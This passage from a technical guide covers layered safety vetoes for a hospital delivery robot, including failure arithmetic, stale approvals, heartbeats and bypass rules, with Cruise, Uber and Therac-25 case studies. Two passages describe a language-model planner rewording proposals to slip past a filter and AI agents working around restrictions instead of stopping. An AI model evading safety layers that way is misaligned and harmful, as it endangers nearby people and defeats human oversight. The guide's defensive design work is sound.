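| One month | $2.7 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| One day | $2.0 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$ |

PL d requires fewer than $10^{-6}$ dangerous failures per hour. If 2% of faults strike both channels together, monthly tests are enough and yearly tests just miss the limit. At 15%, even daily tests are not enough, because testing doesn't reduce the rate of these shared faults. The designer then has to separate the channels or use better components.

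The formula applies to channels that can each stop the robot alone. When a stop needs several parts to all work, such as a scanner, a controller and a set of brakes, their failure rates add. If those rates are $1 \times 10^{-7}$, $0.5 \times 10^{-7}$ and $3 \times 10^{-7}$ respectively, the complete stop has a PFH of $4.5 \times 10^{-7}$. The brakes account for two-thirds of it, so a better scanner would help very little.

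PFD and PFH were not designed for planners that can retry after a rejection. A deterministic check gives the same answer each time it receives the same proposal, but a language-model filter may not. If the filter wrongly accepts one forbidden proposal in 100, and its errors on successive attempts are independent, a planner that rewords the proposal 20 times has an 18% chance of getting it through. The calculation should therefore include a limit on attempts.

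### A nursing robot in the draft of IEC 61508

The next edition of IEC 61508-6 may give more direct guidance on layers with shared parts. The draft that IEC (2025) circulated for voting has a clause on finding the SIL of safety systems with common elements. It distinguishes redundant channels inside one system from multiple protection layers, and classifies safety systems by how independent they are of each other. Its worked example is a biped nursing robot that might collide with somebody. The example is demanding because cutting power to the robot's motors could make it fall on the patient.

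The clause is in an informative annex, so it gives guidance and no requirements. The draft states that readers should not use it for reference, and an assessor who mentions it in a safety case should call it a draft. The vote on the final version closed on 13 November 2026, but IEC (2026) has not yet published it. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition. Besides the nursing robot, the changes include ways to estimate $\beta$ for circuit boards and complex chips, which could help a designer who puts two layers on one chip. Part 2, which contains requirements, will gain new ones on common-cause failures.

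The example probably has roots in the work of Yoshinobu Sato, a Japanese engineer who has helped to revise the standard. Sato's lecture slides *人工知能(AI)と安全* ("Artificial intelligence and safety", 2019) used nursing-care robots and self-driving cars to illustrate protection by multiple layers. Sato's much older study, *Evaluation of Hazard Controllability of an Industrial Robot*, compared a manual power cut-off, an automatic one and a combination of the two for a person entering a robot's work area. The comparison used the expected number of accidents and took the order of events into account. The order matters for the same reason that PFH does, because a cut-off that fails before somebody walks in leaves that person unprotected, while one that fails after they have left may be repaired before anyone enters again.

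### The cost in refused actions

Each extra layer also brings its own false refusals. If three layers each refuse 1% of good actions, independently of one another, the share that the robot loses is

$$1 - 0.99^3 = 0.0297$$

or about 3%. That sounds tolerable, but a delivery consists of many actions. For a task of 20 actions, all three layers have to permit every one, which makes 60 correct answers in a row:

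$$1 - 0.99^{60} = 0.453$$

About 45% of such tasks are interrupted by at least one false refusal. For a robot making 50 deliveries a day, that is about 23 interruptions. If each took a nurse three minutes to sort out, the ward would lose more than an hour of nursing time daily, and staff would have a reason to bypass the layers. To interrupt only 5% of tasks, each layer could wrongly refuse only about one good action in 1,170.

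Errors that the layers share weaken protection, but they also reduce interruptions. If all three layers refused exactly the same 1% of good actions, only 18% of tasks would include a refusal. A designer who separates the layers to improve protection should therefore expect more interruptions and plan for them.

Automatic retries can recover many of these tasks. If a second attempt clears four in five false refusals, perhaps because a reflection on the scanner has gone, the share of interrupted tasks falls from 45% to 11%. But a retry also gives an unsafe action another chance to be permitted. A layer should therefore repeat its check only after it has a new measurement. If it refused an action because the order does not cover it, the refusal should stand until the order changes.

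The process industry has long considered lost production as well as lost protection, and SINTEF's *PDS Method Handbook 2010 Edition* (2009) presents a method that covers both. Considering both for the private office shows when a third layer is worth adding. With the geofence and the capability check alone, about 33% of 20-action tasks are interrupted by a false refusal, and the risk reduction factor is 19. A third layer that also misses one demand in ten and wrongly refuses 1% of good actions raises the share of interrupted tasks to 45%. The risk reduction factor rises only to 19.9 if the third layer uses the same position estimate, but it rises to 190 if that layer measures the robot's position independently.

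## Handling disagreement between layers and failure of a layer

Each added layer is another source of disagreement. The AND rule stops the robot from acting while the layers disagree, but what should happen next depends on why they disagree.

### Four causes of disagreement

| Cause | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The layers check different things | The drive to Station 103 is safe, but nobody ordered it | The refusal stands until someone with authority changes the order |
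| The layers have different information | The navigation software places the robot in the corridor, and the doorway tags place it in an office | Slow down or stop, measure again, and call someone if the mismatch persists |
| The answers refer to different moments | The local safety controller permitted a drive just before a patient stepped out | Discard the old answer and ask again |
| A layer has failed | The capability check has crashed | Go to the safe state prepared for that failure, and repair the layer |

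To tell these apart, software needs more than a yes or no from each layer. Each answer should include the exact action, the time of the measurement, the reason and the values used. The software can then ask, in this order:

1. Did every layer answer in time? If not, treat the silence as a fault.
2. Do all the answers refer to the same action and to recent measurements? If not, ask again. A layer that returns the same old timestamp twice has probably failed.
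3. Where two layers use the same quantity, such as the robot's position, do their values agree within the expected error? If not, the layers have different information.
4. If everything so far is in order, the layers checked different things, and all of them may be right.

A safe but unauthorised drive therefore needs no reconciling.

When the layers have conflicting information, the robot should do only what would be acceptable whichever layer is right. If one layer's data places it in a public corridor and another's places it in an office, it can stand still but shouldn't start recording video. Averaging the two positions would be worse than choosing either, since the average might lie inside the wall between them.

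### Why the layers should not vote

Engineers often combine three sensors by majority vote. Three scanners that cover the same stretch of corridor should agree, so if one differs from the other two, it is probably faulty. If each scanner misses one person in 100, and the misses are independent, a two-out-of-three vote misses about one in 3,400. The vote also prevents a single faulty scanner from keeping the robot idle.

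The three veto layers need not agree. When a patient steps in front of the robot, the login and the order are still valid, so a majority vote would let the robot drive on, two to one.

The loss of protection is easy to calculate. Suppose that only one layer can detect a hazard, and that it does so every time. Under majority voting, its refusal takes effect only if at least one of the other layers happens to refuse the same action by mistake. If each of them wrongly refuses 1% of actions, the chance of this is

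$$1 - 0.99^2 = 0.0199$$

so the vote would let through 98% of the hazardous actions that a perfect layer had refused. Adding up confidence scores has the same flaw, because a very secure login would partly offset a person in the way. Voting belongs inside a layer, among sensors that measure the same thing.

### An approval that is out of date when the motors respond

In one possible design, each layer returns one decision per action, and a gateway stores the decisions until it has all three. The hospital robot is driving at 1.2 m/s, and the planner proposes to continue along the corridor.

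| Time | Event | Distance travelled since the scan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The scanner takes a reading, which shows a clear corridor | 0 m |
| 60 ms | The local safety controller permits the action | 0.07 m |
| 110 ms | The capability check permits it | 0.13 m |
| 150 ms | A patient steps out 1.4 m ahead of the robot and stands still | 0.18 m |
| 380 ms | Platform authorisation permits it, after a slow network reply | 0.46 m |
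| 400 ms | The gateway releases the command | 0.48 m |
| 450 ms | The motors respond | 0.54 m |

Each layer's answer was correct when it was given, but by the time the motors respond, the scan is 450 ms old and the patient has been in the way for 300 ms. This kind of flaw is known in computer security as "time of check to time of use".

At 450 ms the robot has 1.04 m of clearance and needs 0.95 m to stop, so a new check at that point would prevent the collision. If the next check happens only with the next proposal, at 1,000 ms, 0.38 m of clearance remains. The robot travels 0.30 m of that before the brakes act and hits the patient at about 1.1 m/s.

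### Remedies for stale approvals

The simplest remedy is a short expiry. Let $d$ be the shortest distance at which somebody could suddenly appear, $v$ the speed and $d_{\text{stop}}$ the stopping distance with its margin. A permission based on a clear scan can then last at most

$$T = \frac{d - d_{\text{stop}}}{v}$$

counted from the scan itself. With $d = 1.4$ m, this gives 0.375 s. The permission in the timeline would have expired before the gateway could release the command, and the robot would have braked.

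Near a blind corner where people can appear 1.0 m away, the time limit falls to 0.04 s, too short for almost any layer that answers over a network. Halving the robot's speed to 0.6 m/s raises the limit to 0.9 s. Slowing down is often the easier way to cope with a slow layer.

The drawback of a short expiry is that late responses interrupt the robot. Chepuri and Srivastava point out that for physical robots, rare long delays matter more than the average delay. If a layer usually responds in 50 ms but takes 400 ms for one action in 100, a limit of 375 ms interrupts that action.

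Rechecking at execution works better for anything that changes quickly. The local safety controller checks just before the motors respond and keeps checking while the robot moves, as the excavator software does every 10 ms. At that interval, a robot moving at 1.2 m/s travels only 12 mm between checks. There is still a delay between scanning and braking, but the stopping distance already includes it.

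A supervisor can't renew an approval every 10 ms. When approvals are this slow to obtain, software can instead recheck the facts behind them: whether the order still has the same version number, the same program still controls the robot, and the door is still open.

A third remedy is to increase the safety margin as the information ages. If people walk at up to 1.6 m/s and a distance measurement is 0.3 s old, somebody may now be 0.48 m closer than measured, so the controller subtracts that amount from the clearance.

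The same idea can be applied to labels. Suppose a vision-language model labels an obstacle as a linen cart, and the robot keeps 0.2 m away from carts and 1.2 m away from people. After the camera takes the picture, the margin can move gradually from one distance to the other:

$$m(\Delta) = 1.2 - (1.2 - 0.2)\,e^{-\Delta/T_m}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the age of the picture, and $T_m$ sets how quickly the label loses its value. With $T_m = 0.5$ s, the margin is 0.59 m after 0.25 s and 1.06 m after 1 s. The robot can pass close to a cart it has just identified, but it does not rely on that label after a nurse has walked up behind the cart.

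The clock that sets the margin must start when the camera takes the picture. If the model needs 0.3 s to answer, the margin should already be 0.65 m when the answer arrives. Starting the clock only then would allow the robot to pass at 0.2 m. An unreadable answer or a crashed model must count as "person", and a "person" label should keep its full margin until a label from a newer picture replaces it.

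Choosing $T_m$ means guessing how quickly scenes change, and even a fresh label can be wrong. A growing margin is therefore useful for planning a comfortable route around obstacles, but the protective stop should still rely on a scanner that treats all obstacles alike.

### When a layer goes silent

A layer that crashes usually stops sending messages. Designers detect this by having each layer send a heartbeat, a short message at regular intervals, and making the robot stop if any layer's heartbeats fail to arrive for a set time.

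At 1.2 m/s, the robot travels 0.6 m during a 0.5 s heartbeat timeout before it starts braking, which lengthens its stopping distance from 0.95 m to 1.55 m. A shorter timeout reduces this distance but causes more false stops. The table is based on ten heartbeats a second, of which the network loses 1% at random.

| Missed heartbeats before a stop | Silence | Extra travel | False stops |
|---|---|---|---|
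| 2 | 0.2 s | 0.24 m | 3.6 an hour |
| 3 | 0.3 s | 0.36 m | One in 28 hours |
| 5 | 0.5 s | 0.60 m | One in 32 years |

Real wireless networks tend to lose messages in bursts, so the last column is optimistic. The most urgent heartbeat, from the local safety controller, should travel over a wire, where a much shorter timeout is practical.

Integrators also need to check the length of each timeout on the actual machine, since it is of little use to know only that one exists. For the one endpoint whose communications Spot's firmware verifies, Boston Dynamics allows a timeout of up to 65,530 seconds, or about 18 hours.

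A simple heartbeat can continue after the layer sending it has failed, for example if a network device keeps repeating the last message. A challenge-response check prevents this by requiring a new reply each time. On Spot, a wrong reply doesn't reset the timeout, so the robot eventually stops if it receives only repeats of an old message.

However, a capability check whose rules failed to load might still answer every challenge while permitting every action. A more useful challenge is a test proposal that the check should refuse, such as a delivery to a room that doesn't exist. If the check permits it, the check has failed. The gateway must discard test proposals afterwards so that none can reach the motors.

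The right response depends on which layer has gone silent:

| Silent layer | What the robot has lost | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Platform authorisation | Evidence of who controls it | Brake under control and wait |
| Capability check | Evidence that the task is still authorised | Brake, or finish a short move to a marked bay if the order allowed this in advance |
| Local safety controller | Protection for people nearby | Brake at once, through hardware that acts when the controller's signal disappears |

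Chepuri and Srivastava also warn against letting a controller carry out the planner's raw command when the authorisation program has crashed. They propose that every command must pass through that program to reach the motors. Start-up needs particular care because a script that starts the motor controller a few seconds before the capability check lets the robot move without that check for those seconds.

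### Fault reactions, latches and resets

The 2003 edition of IEC 61511-1 specifies what must happen after a test finds a dangerous fault. Going to the safe state is always acceptable. Whether the plant may keep running instead depends on what protection is left:

- If another channel still works, the plant may run during the repair, but only for the repair time assumed in the failure calculation.
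- If there is no other channel and demands are rare, the same time limit applies, and other measures must reduce the risk by at least as much as the faulty function did.
- If there is no other channel and the function works continuously, the plant must go to the safe state. Detecting the fault and reacting to it must take less time than the hazardous event needs to occur.

For the hospital robot, the rule for rare demands suits a failed package check. Deliveries could continue for a while if a nurse scanned every package with separate equipment that was at least as reliable. The local safety controller is needed around people all day, so the rule for continuous functions fits it better. If a patient is standing 1.4 m ahead, the robot needs 0.45 m to brake and covers the other 0.95 m in 0.79 s. A timeout of 0.5 s and a delay of 0.25 s total 0.75 s, so the robot stops 5 cm from the patient,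 and a designer should want a larger margin.

Allowing a system to keep running during repairs makes sense for a refinery, where a shutdown is expensive and brings its own risks. There is less reason to allow this for a delivery robot, which staff can simply park.

If the reaction to a fault depends on a person responding to an alarm, the standard treats the alarm as part of the safety system. A message on a nurse's tablet that reads "scanner fault, please stop the robot" would have to be as dependable as the stop itself, so an automatic stop is easier to build.

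The standard also requires stops to latch, which means the system must hold the plant in a safe state until somebody initiates a reset, unless the safety requirements specify otherwise. The hospital robot needs that exception for stops caused by people in its way, but stops caused by faults should latch. If a loose cable kept disconnecting the scanner for a second at a time, a robot without a latch would set off again after each interruption, although its scanner might fail again at any moment.

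A reset should come from a person who can see the robot, and the planner must not be able to send one. The reset should fail if the fault is still present. A successful reset only clears the latch and doesn't restart the robot.

### A cancelled action may still be running

Stopping an action involves several programs, and one of them may report success too early. *CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for robot agents in which a supervisor program manages deadlines and cancellation, and an acknowledged cancellation does not count as proof that the robot has stopped. Zhang and colleagues have tested the framework only in simulation, but this rule is sound for any robot.

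Suppose a technician takes over the delivery robot and the navigation software returns "cancelled", but the motor controller still has half a second of speed commands queued. The robot then rolls another 0.6 m, perhaps while the technician is reaching for a wheel.

Proof that the robot has stopped has to come from a measurement, such as wheel sensors reading zero for 0.2 s. The robot should stop within a second from 1.2 m/s. If it doesn't, the local safety controller should engage the brakes directly. Until the measurement arrives, every other program should treat the robot as moving.

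### When stopping is dangerous

Some machines are not safe when they lose power, and sometimes the prepared fallback is also dangerous.

| Situation | Danger of cutting the power | Prepared fallback | When the fallback is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing legged robot | It falls | Sit down, then cut the power | Someone is under it |
| Flying drone | It drops | Hover, then land at an approved spot | Someone is at the landing spot |
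| Raised load | The load may fall | Brakes that hold without power, and lowering by a person | Someone is under the load |
| Robot pressing on a person | The pressure may remain | Stay still and release the brakes by hand | The robot may roll, for example on a ramp |

These fallbacks take time and need working parts. A legged robot with a failed knee motor may be unable to sit, and a hovering drone uses up its battery. The designer therefore needs to rank the fallbacks and set a time limit on each. For example, the robot tries to sit, and its power goes off after three seconds whether or not it has succeeded.

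For parts that do not go to a safe state when they lose power, IEC 61511-1 requires the designer to detect broken wiring and lost power and to secure the supply, for instance with a battery. On a drone, this would mean reserving enough charge for landing before the capability check permits take-off.

Standards for legged robots are at an early stage. ISO has been working on ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. The nursing robot in the draft of IEC 61508-6 raises the same difficulty. Meanwhile, an assessor can ask the maker how often the controlled sit fails and how far from its feet the robot can land. A humanoid 1.7 m tall can strike someone about 1.7 m away when it topples, so a separation distance that covers only walking and braking is too short.

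### The Cruise collision of October 2023

A fallback can also injure someone after the machine has reached a safe state. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent.

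| Time from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.3 s | The software correctly classifies the pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 s | It sends braking and steering commands because something occupies the road ahead |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 30 km/h, and the software records a side impact |
| 1.78 s | The car stands still, with her underneath |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over |
| Within 5 s | Remote assistants connect while the car is moving |
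| 5.8 s | Wheel slip triggers a fault mode, which slows the car gradually |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good |

It had dragged her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, also describes the vehicle stopping, then moving again and dragging her about 20 feet, in its consent order with Cruise.

The pullover was a deliberate safety feature. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software chose between pulling out of traffic and staying put based on features of the collision, including the location and apparent severity of the impact. It chose to pull over because it misclassified a frontal impact as a side impact. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and reported that the corrected version would have stayed put. Cruise later said in its summary of the commissioned findings that a map error had contributed, because the software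 had not recognised that the car was already in the outermost lane and so had no need to pull over.

Heartbeats and self-tests would probably not have helped, since Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. The perception layers had different information. Before the impact, the software had lost track of the pedestrian but still detected an obstacle, and it cautiously braked for it. After the impact, it relied on the collision detector alone, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The car stopped dragging her because of wheel slip, which the software did not connect with a person. Without the slip, the car might have continued for up to 30 m.

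*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) notes that one would have expected the car to ask its remote assistants for guidance after the first stop. The car waited 0.05 s, too short for anyone to respond. Koopman recommends that a vehicle wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision and not move until the position of every vulnerable person, including anyone under the vehicle, is unambiguous. He also criticises the industry's term for the goal of such manoeuvres, "minimal risk condition", because it refers only to a stable stop and doesn't guarantee that the risk is minimal.

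In a layered veto, pulling over would count as a new action that needs every layer's permission in the current state. The local safety controller would permit it only if it had positive evidence that the space around and under the car was clear.

However, a stationary car can cause a second crash or block an ambulance, and Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis stranded in traffic may have influenced the design. Waiting might be the greater danger on a motorway, but it rarely is in a hospital corridor, so a delivery robot that has touched someone there should stay where it is until a person has checked the situation.

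### Repeated refusals and deadlock

Robots that stop when in doubt will sometimes get stuck. Suppose two delivery robots meet in a narrow corridor. Each local safety controller prevents its robot from advancing while the other is so close, and each planner waits for the way to clear. Neither robot completes its delivery, even though all the layers are working and all the heartbeats arrive.

No layer should relax its rule to end a deadlock. The fleet software can propose that one robot back into the nearest bay, and the layers check this like any other action. If that fails, a progress timer should trigger a call for help, for example when a robot with a current order has not moved for two minutes.

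The pattern of refusals often points to the cause:

- If the capability check keeps refusing the same destination, the likely cause is bad input, so the software should stop accepting that proposal after perhaps three attempts and alert someone.
- If the local safety controller keeps refusing at one spot, somebody should look for new furniture or a reflective surface there.
- If two layers refuse in turn as the planner revises its proposal, their rules probably conflict, and the designer has to change one of them.

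The planner also needs a rough indication of what went wrong, especially if it learns from experience. Zhang and colleagues record separately whether a movement worked, whether the action was acceptable and whether the whole task succeeded, marking each as true, false or unknown. A single "failed" would not show whether the motor, the destination or a remembered rule was at fault, so a planner that received only that result whenever a bed blocked the corridor might wrongly learn that Station 101 was off limits.

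### False alarms that keep a robot idle

An attacker can exploit this caution with false warnings or repeated replanning, which Chepuri and Srivastava call availability manipulation. Their design doesn't prevent physical obstruction or a flood of network messages either.

The response to an alarm should depend on its source. A scanner or a stop button must stop the robot every time, even if somebody is abusing it. Limiting how often the button works would be a serious mistake, because a real emergency may follow many false alarms.

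Unlike a layer, a printed notice or a spoken warning can't veto an action by itself. The planner shouldn't ignore a "Wet floor: wait here" sign, because it may well be true. But it can limit its response by pausing for two minutes, asking the staff, and then continuing at half speed if nobody answers and all three layers permit it. The lower speed is also appropriate if the floor is wet. If the notice is false and affects all 50 of the day's deliveries, the pauses add 100 minutes in total, whereas an unlimited wait would prevent every delivery.

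The hospital still needs a porter who can carry urgent medicine by hand, because none of these limits prevents someone from blocking the robot for hours.

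## Preventing and managing bypasses

A robot that often stops for no good reason gives people a motive to bypass its veto layers. A technician switches off a scanner that reacts to reflections, a developer connects a test program directly to the motor controller, or a project team removes a sensor to save money. The layers may still work as designed, but some actions no longer pass through them, and the calculations in earlier sections assume that every action does.

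Technicians sometimes have to bypass a layer to test or repair it, and the standards allow this under certain conditions.

### Five kinds of bypass

| Kind | Example on the delivery robot | Sign that reveals it | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second command path | A test program sends speeds directly to the motor controller | The motors run when no permission is in force | A motor controller that accepts commands from one source only |
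| Layer switched off to end false refusals | Staff turn off the scanner's side zones because a shiny door keeps stopping the robot | Refusals at that spot drop to zero, and nobody has recorded a repair | A quick repair service, so that reporting the fault is easier than switching off the layer |
| Maintenance override left on | The package check is still off a week after the repair | An override is older than its time limit | Overrides that expire by themselves |
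| Changed configuration | A map update drops a private office from the list of forbidden rooms | The file's checksum differs from the approved one | Approval of every change, and a layer that refuses all actions if its checksum is wrong |
| Layer removed in a redesign | The new model has camera software instead of a bumper switch | A row in the hazard table has lost its layer | Written reasons for every layer, and a new hazard analysis before anyone removes one |

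Software can look for a second command path by comparing the distance the wheel sensors recorded under motor power with the total distance of the authorised journeys in the permission log. If the wheels covered 4.2 km in a day and the authorised journeys add up to 3.9 km, the other 300 m needs an explanation.

When staff switch off a layer, the change is easy to miss because fewer refusals look like an improvement. Suppose the local safety controller normally averages 12 independent false stops a day. The chance of a day with none is $e^{-12}$, or about one in 160,000, so a single day without one is enough reason to inspect its scanner.

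A bypass leaves the least evidence when a redesign removes a veto layer. The new robot model never had that layer, so its logs don't record the loss, and engineers can find it only by comparing the new design with the old hazard table.

### The Uber test car

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo XC90, had factory-fitted emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), this braking was active when a person drove but switched off automatically whenever Uber's software took control.

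Uber's own software reacted more weakly. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², it withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the human operator time to take over. It did not alert the operator at the start of that second. If braking within that limit still could not prevent the collision after the delay, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually. It was not designed to brake hard only to make an impact less severe.

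The software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed its response by the programmed one second, and the car hit her at 63 km/h. The NTSB's speed data imply that the car would have hit her at roughly 28 km/h if it had braked at 7 m/s² as soon as the software recognised the emergency. This estimate ignores the time the brakes take to build up force.

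Early coverage in the Los Angeles Times (2018) gave one motive for all of this, quoting the NTSB's preliminary report that emergency braking was off under computer control "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". The final report gives different reasons for two decisions. Uber introduced the one-second delay because it was worried about false alarms. It switched off Volvo's system because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for choosing between commands from Volvo's system and Uber's.

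Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own braking active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed perfect sensors, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also found that the standard car either avoided a dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television show on her phone. But Uber had been relying on her more and more. About five months earlier it had removed the second operator from its cars, and supervisors rarely looked at the videos of the remaining one. Each of these decisions had its own justification, and the company had no dedicated safety manager to consider them together. A robot designer can avoid this problem by keeping one list of every removed or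 weakened protection and reviewing the whole list before adding to it.

The technical conflict was also solvable. When testing resumed nine months after the crash, Uber had changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's braking on. In a veto architecture, any layer may stop the machine, so the harder of two competing brake commands takes precedence.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine from the Canadian company AECL. Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, and its computer mostly added convenience. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, describe how AECL relied more on software for safety in the new machine and did not duplicate all the old safety hardware. Eleven machines were in use, and between June 1985 and January 1987 there were six known accidents involving massive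 overdoses, some of them fatal.

AECL's exact reasons are uncertain. Leveson and Turner suggest two that were becoming common in industry: companies decided that hardware backups were not worth the expense, or they trusted software more than hardware. A company can therefore remove a layer because it seems redundant, even if nobody finds it annoying.

The Therac-20 shows why that impression is unreliable. Leveson and Turner report that it contained the same software error implicated in the deaths at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, but its hardware interlocks mitigated the consequences. The error was discovered only after the Therac-25 accidents. Years of use without injury had therefore been evidence for the software and interlocks together, but AECL kept the software in the Therac-25 without the interlocks.

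A manager could easily make the same mistake with a delivery robot that has not hit anyone in two years, and conclude that its planner drives well enough to do without a scanner. The test is how often the scanner had to stop the robot, which the number of collisions does not show. If the scanner made 3,000 necessary stops in those two years, the planner is not ready to drive without it.

AECL's 1983 safety analysis apparently left out software errors. It gave the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of $10^{-11}$ without justification. An analysis of removing a layer has to cover whatever replaces it, including how the replacement can fail.

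After the accidents, AECL added a circuit that Leveson and Turner describe as an independent safety mechanism because it stops the beam after a single pulse if the radiation is too high. They also recommend recording the reasons for design decisions so that later changes don't accidentally undo them. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that the hardware backups still in use are often controlled by software. An assessor who sees "hardware stop" on a robot's data sheet should trace the wire from the button to the motor power and check whether the stop depends on software.

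### Removing the reason to defeat a safeguard

Most people who defeat a safeguard are just trying to finish a job. In 2006 HVBG, then the federation of German accident insurers, published *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* ("Defeating protective devices on machines"), a survey of the metalworking industry. It estimated that people had defeated about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines, permanently or temporarily. The figure is approximate because it comes from questionnaires, but a practice this common cannot be the work of a few reckless individuals. People had ordinary motives, such as working faster and finding faults more easily.

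ISO 14119, the standard for interlocks on machine guards, requires the designer to look for reasons why somebody might defeat an interlock and to remove or reduce them, for instance by adding an operating mode for a task that the guard would otherwise prevent. It also describes measures that make defeat harder, such as mounting the switch out of reach, fastening it permanently, using an individually coded actuator, and having the control system check that the switch changes state when it should.

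An annex to the standard provides a table for finding the motives. The designer lists every task in every operating mode, asks whether people can do it without defeating the interlock, and notes what they would gain by defeating it. The same method works for layers that have nothing to do with guards:

| Task | Possible with all layers on? | What a bypass would gain | Better remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
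| Getting past a bed in the corridor | No, the robot waits | Several minutes per delivery | A brake release, so that a nurse can push the robot past |
| Redirecting an urgent package | Yes, with a new signed order | No form to fill in | A short form with the old order already entered |
| Cleaning the compartment | No, it opens only for a delivery | A door that stays open | A cleaning mode with the motors off |
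| Finding a fault in the scanner | No, the robot will not move | A robot that moves during the search | A slow maintenance mode with an enabling device |

Three of the four tasks are impossible with all the layers on, so staff would have to either leave the job undone or break the rule. Training and warning signs will not change that. The second task is possible but tedious, so the designer should compare how long it takes with and without a bypass. If a new order takes three minutes and switching off the capability check takes ten seconds, some people will switch off the check.

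Because false refusals are a motive too, a designer who makes a layer more cautious should count the extra interruptions as a safety cost.

### What IEC 61511 requires

The process industry has detailed rules for bypasses because its plants run for months without stopping, and technicians have to test and repair the safety equipment during that time. Most of these rules carry over to robots.

Under the 2003 edition of IEC 61511-1, the safety requirements specification must cover bypasses and how staff will clear them, and the design must minimise the need for them while the plant is running. Bypass switches need a key lock or password, and an alarm or procedure must alert the operator when any part of the safety system is bypassed. A bypass must not disable alarms or the manual shutdown. Staff must return every bypass to its normal position before the hazards are present again, for instance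 at start-up after validation. Operators need training in when they may use the switches, and regular inspections must check for unauthorised modifications.

The 2016 edition adds conditions for running with a device in bypass. As quoted by the trade website Instrumentation Tools, it permits this only if a hazard analysis has found that compensating measures are in place and reduce the risk enough. These measures are temporary, planned and documented ways of managing the risk while the safety system is degraded. Every bypass must be authorised, indicated and logged, and operators need to know how long it may last and what to do before removing it.

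The standard leaves the time limit to the user. In his Kenexis podcast, Marszal says the limit should come from the failure calculation, which already assumes how long a repair or test will take. A common assumption is 72 hours, which he says came from asking whether a device that fails at 5.30 on a Friday afternoon can wait for Monday's day shift to repair it.

The effect of a bypass on protection is simple to calculate. Let $f$ be the share of time that a layer spends in bypass without compensating measures, and suppose demands arrive evenly. Then:

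$$\text{PFD}_{\text{actual}} = f + (1-f)\,\text{PFD}$$

The layer's risk reduction factor cannot exceed $1/f$, however good the layer is. The table applies this limit to a layer with a PFD of 0.01, which has a factor of 100 when nobody bypasses it.

| Time in bypass per year | Highest possible factor | Factor of this layer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 1,095 | 92 |
| 72 hours | 122 | 55 |
| One week | 52 | 34 |
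| One month | 12 | 11 |

A forgotten override that lasts a month removes nearly nine-tenths of the protection for that year. The actual loss may be larger, because demands are unlikely to be spread evenly over the year. Staff often bypass layers during repairs and unusual work, when other things are also more likely to go wrong.

For the protective stop, which the robot needs all day, the number of people exposed is the better measure of a bypass. If 50 people step in front of the robot in a ten-hour day, a one-hour bypass leaves about five of them unprotected.

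A person can sometimes stand in for the missing layer. Marszal advises specifying what that person watches, at what value they act and what they do, then asking whether a human can manage it in the time available. Suppose an attendant with a stop button walks beside the delivery robot and takes 1.5 s to react. At 1.2 m/s the robot needs 2.45 m to stop, including the margin, compared with 0.95 m under its own controller. At 0.3 m/s it needs 0.68 m with the attendant, so the measure is reasonable at low speed.

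Relying on an attendant to stop the robot is reasonable only for short periods. The NTSB concluded from research in several industries that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures, and get worse as failures become rarer. After the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Uber limited its operators to four hours per shift in the driver's seat. An attendant whose robot almost never needs stopping should probably have a shorter limit.

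Engineers can also "force" an input or output in a safety controller, which means fixing its value whatever the sensors and logic indicate. Forcing a scanner's input to "clear" would have the same effect as removing the scanner. Marszal recalls that engineers once considered forcing completely unacceptable. The standard now bars it from normal programs and operating procedures but, as he reads it, allows it for maintenance with a written procedure and controlled access. The equivalent for a robot is a developer's debugging tool that can overwrite live values, which should not work while the robot is in service.

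A permanent change needs a stricter process than a bypass. The 2003 edition requires an analysis of the change's effect on safety before work begins. If the change affects safety, the designers return to the earliest stage of the work that it affects. For a removed layer, that is the hazard analysis. Any change to the program logic requires a full test of the function by default. A team that changes its robot's rules every week has to automate that test or make fewer changes.

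### Keeping bypasses out of the planner's reach

A language-model planner can produce bypasses that nobody intended. Anthropic (October 2026) reported in "Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use" that AI agents had worked around restrictions instead of stopping. A planner trying to complete a delivery may treat a refusal as another obstacle, and it can try far more alternatives in an hour than a nurse in a hurry could.

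The planner must therefore hold no credential and have no route that avoids a layer. Telling it in its prompt to respect the layers is worthwhile but does not count as protection. Once the gateway alone holds the platform's credentials and can reach the motor controller, as described earlier, the designer still has to close three kinds of access:

- **Settings.** The planner cannot write to the maps, rules, speed limits or software of any layer. It also cannot run programs on a computer that can.
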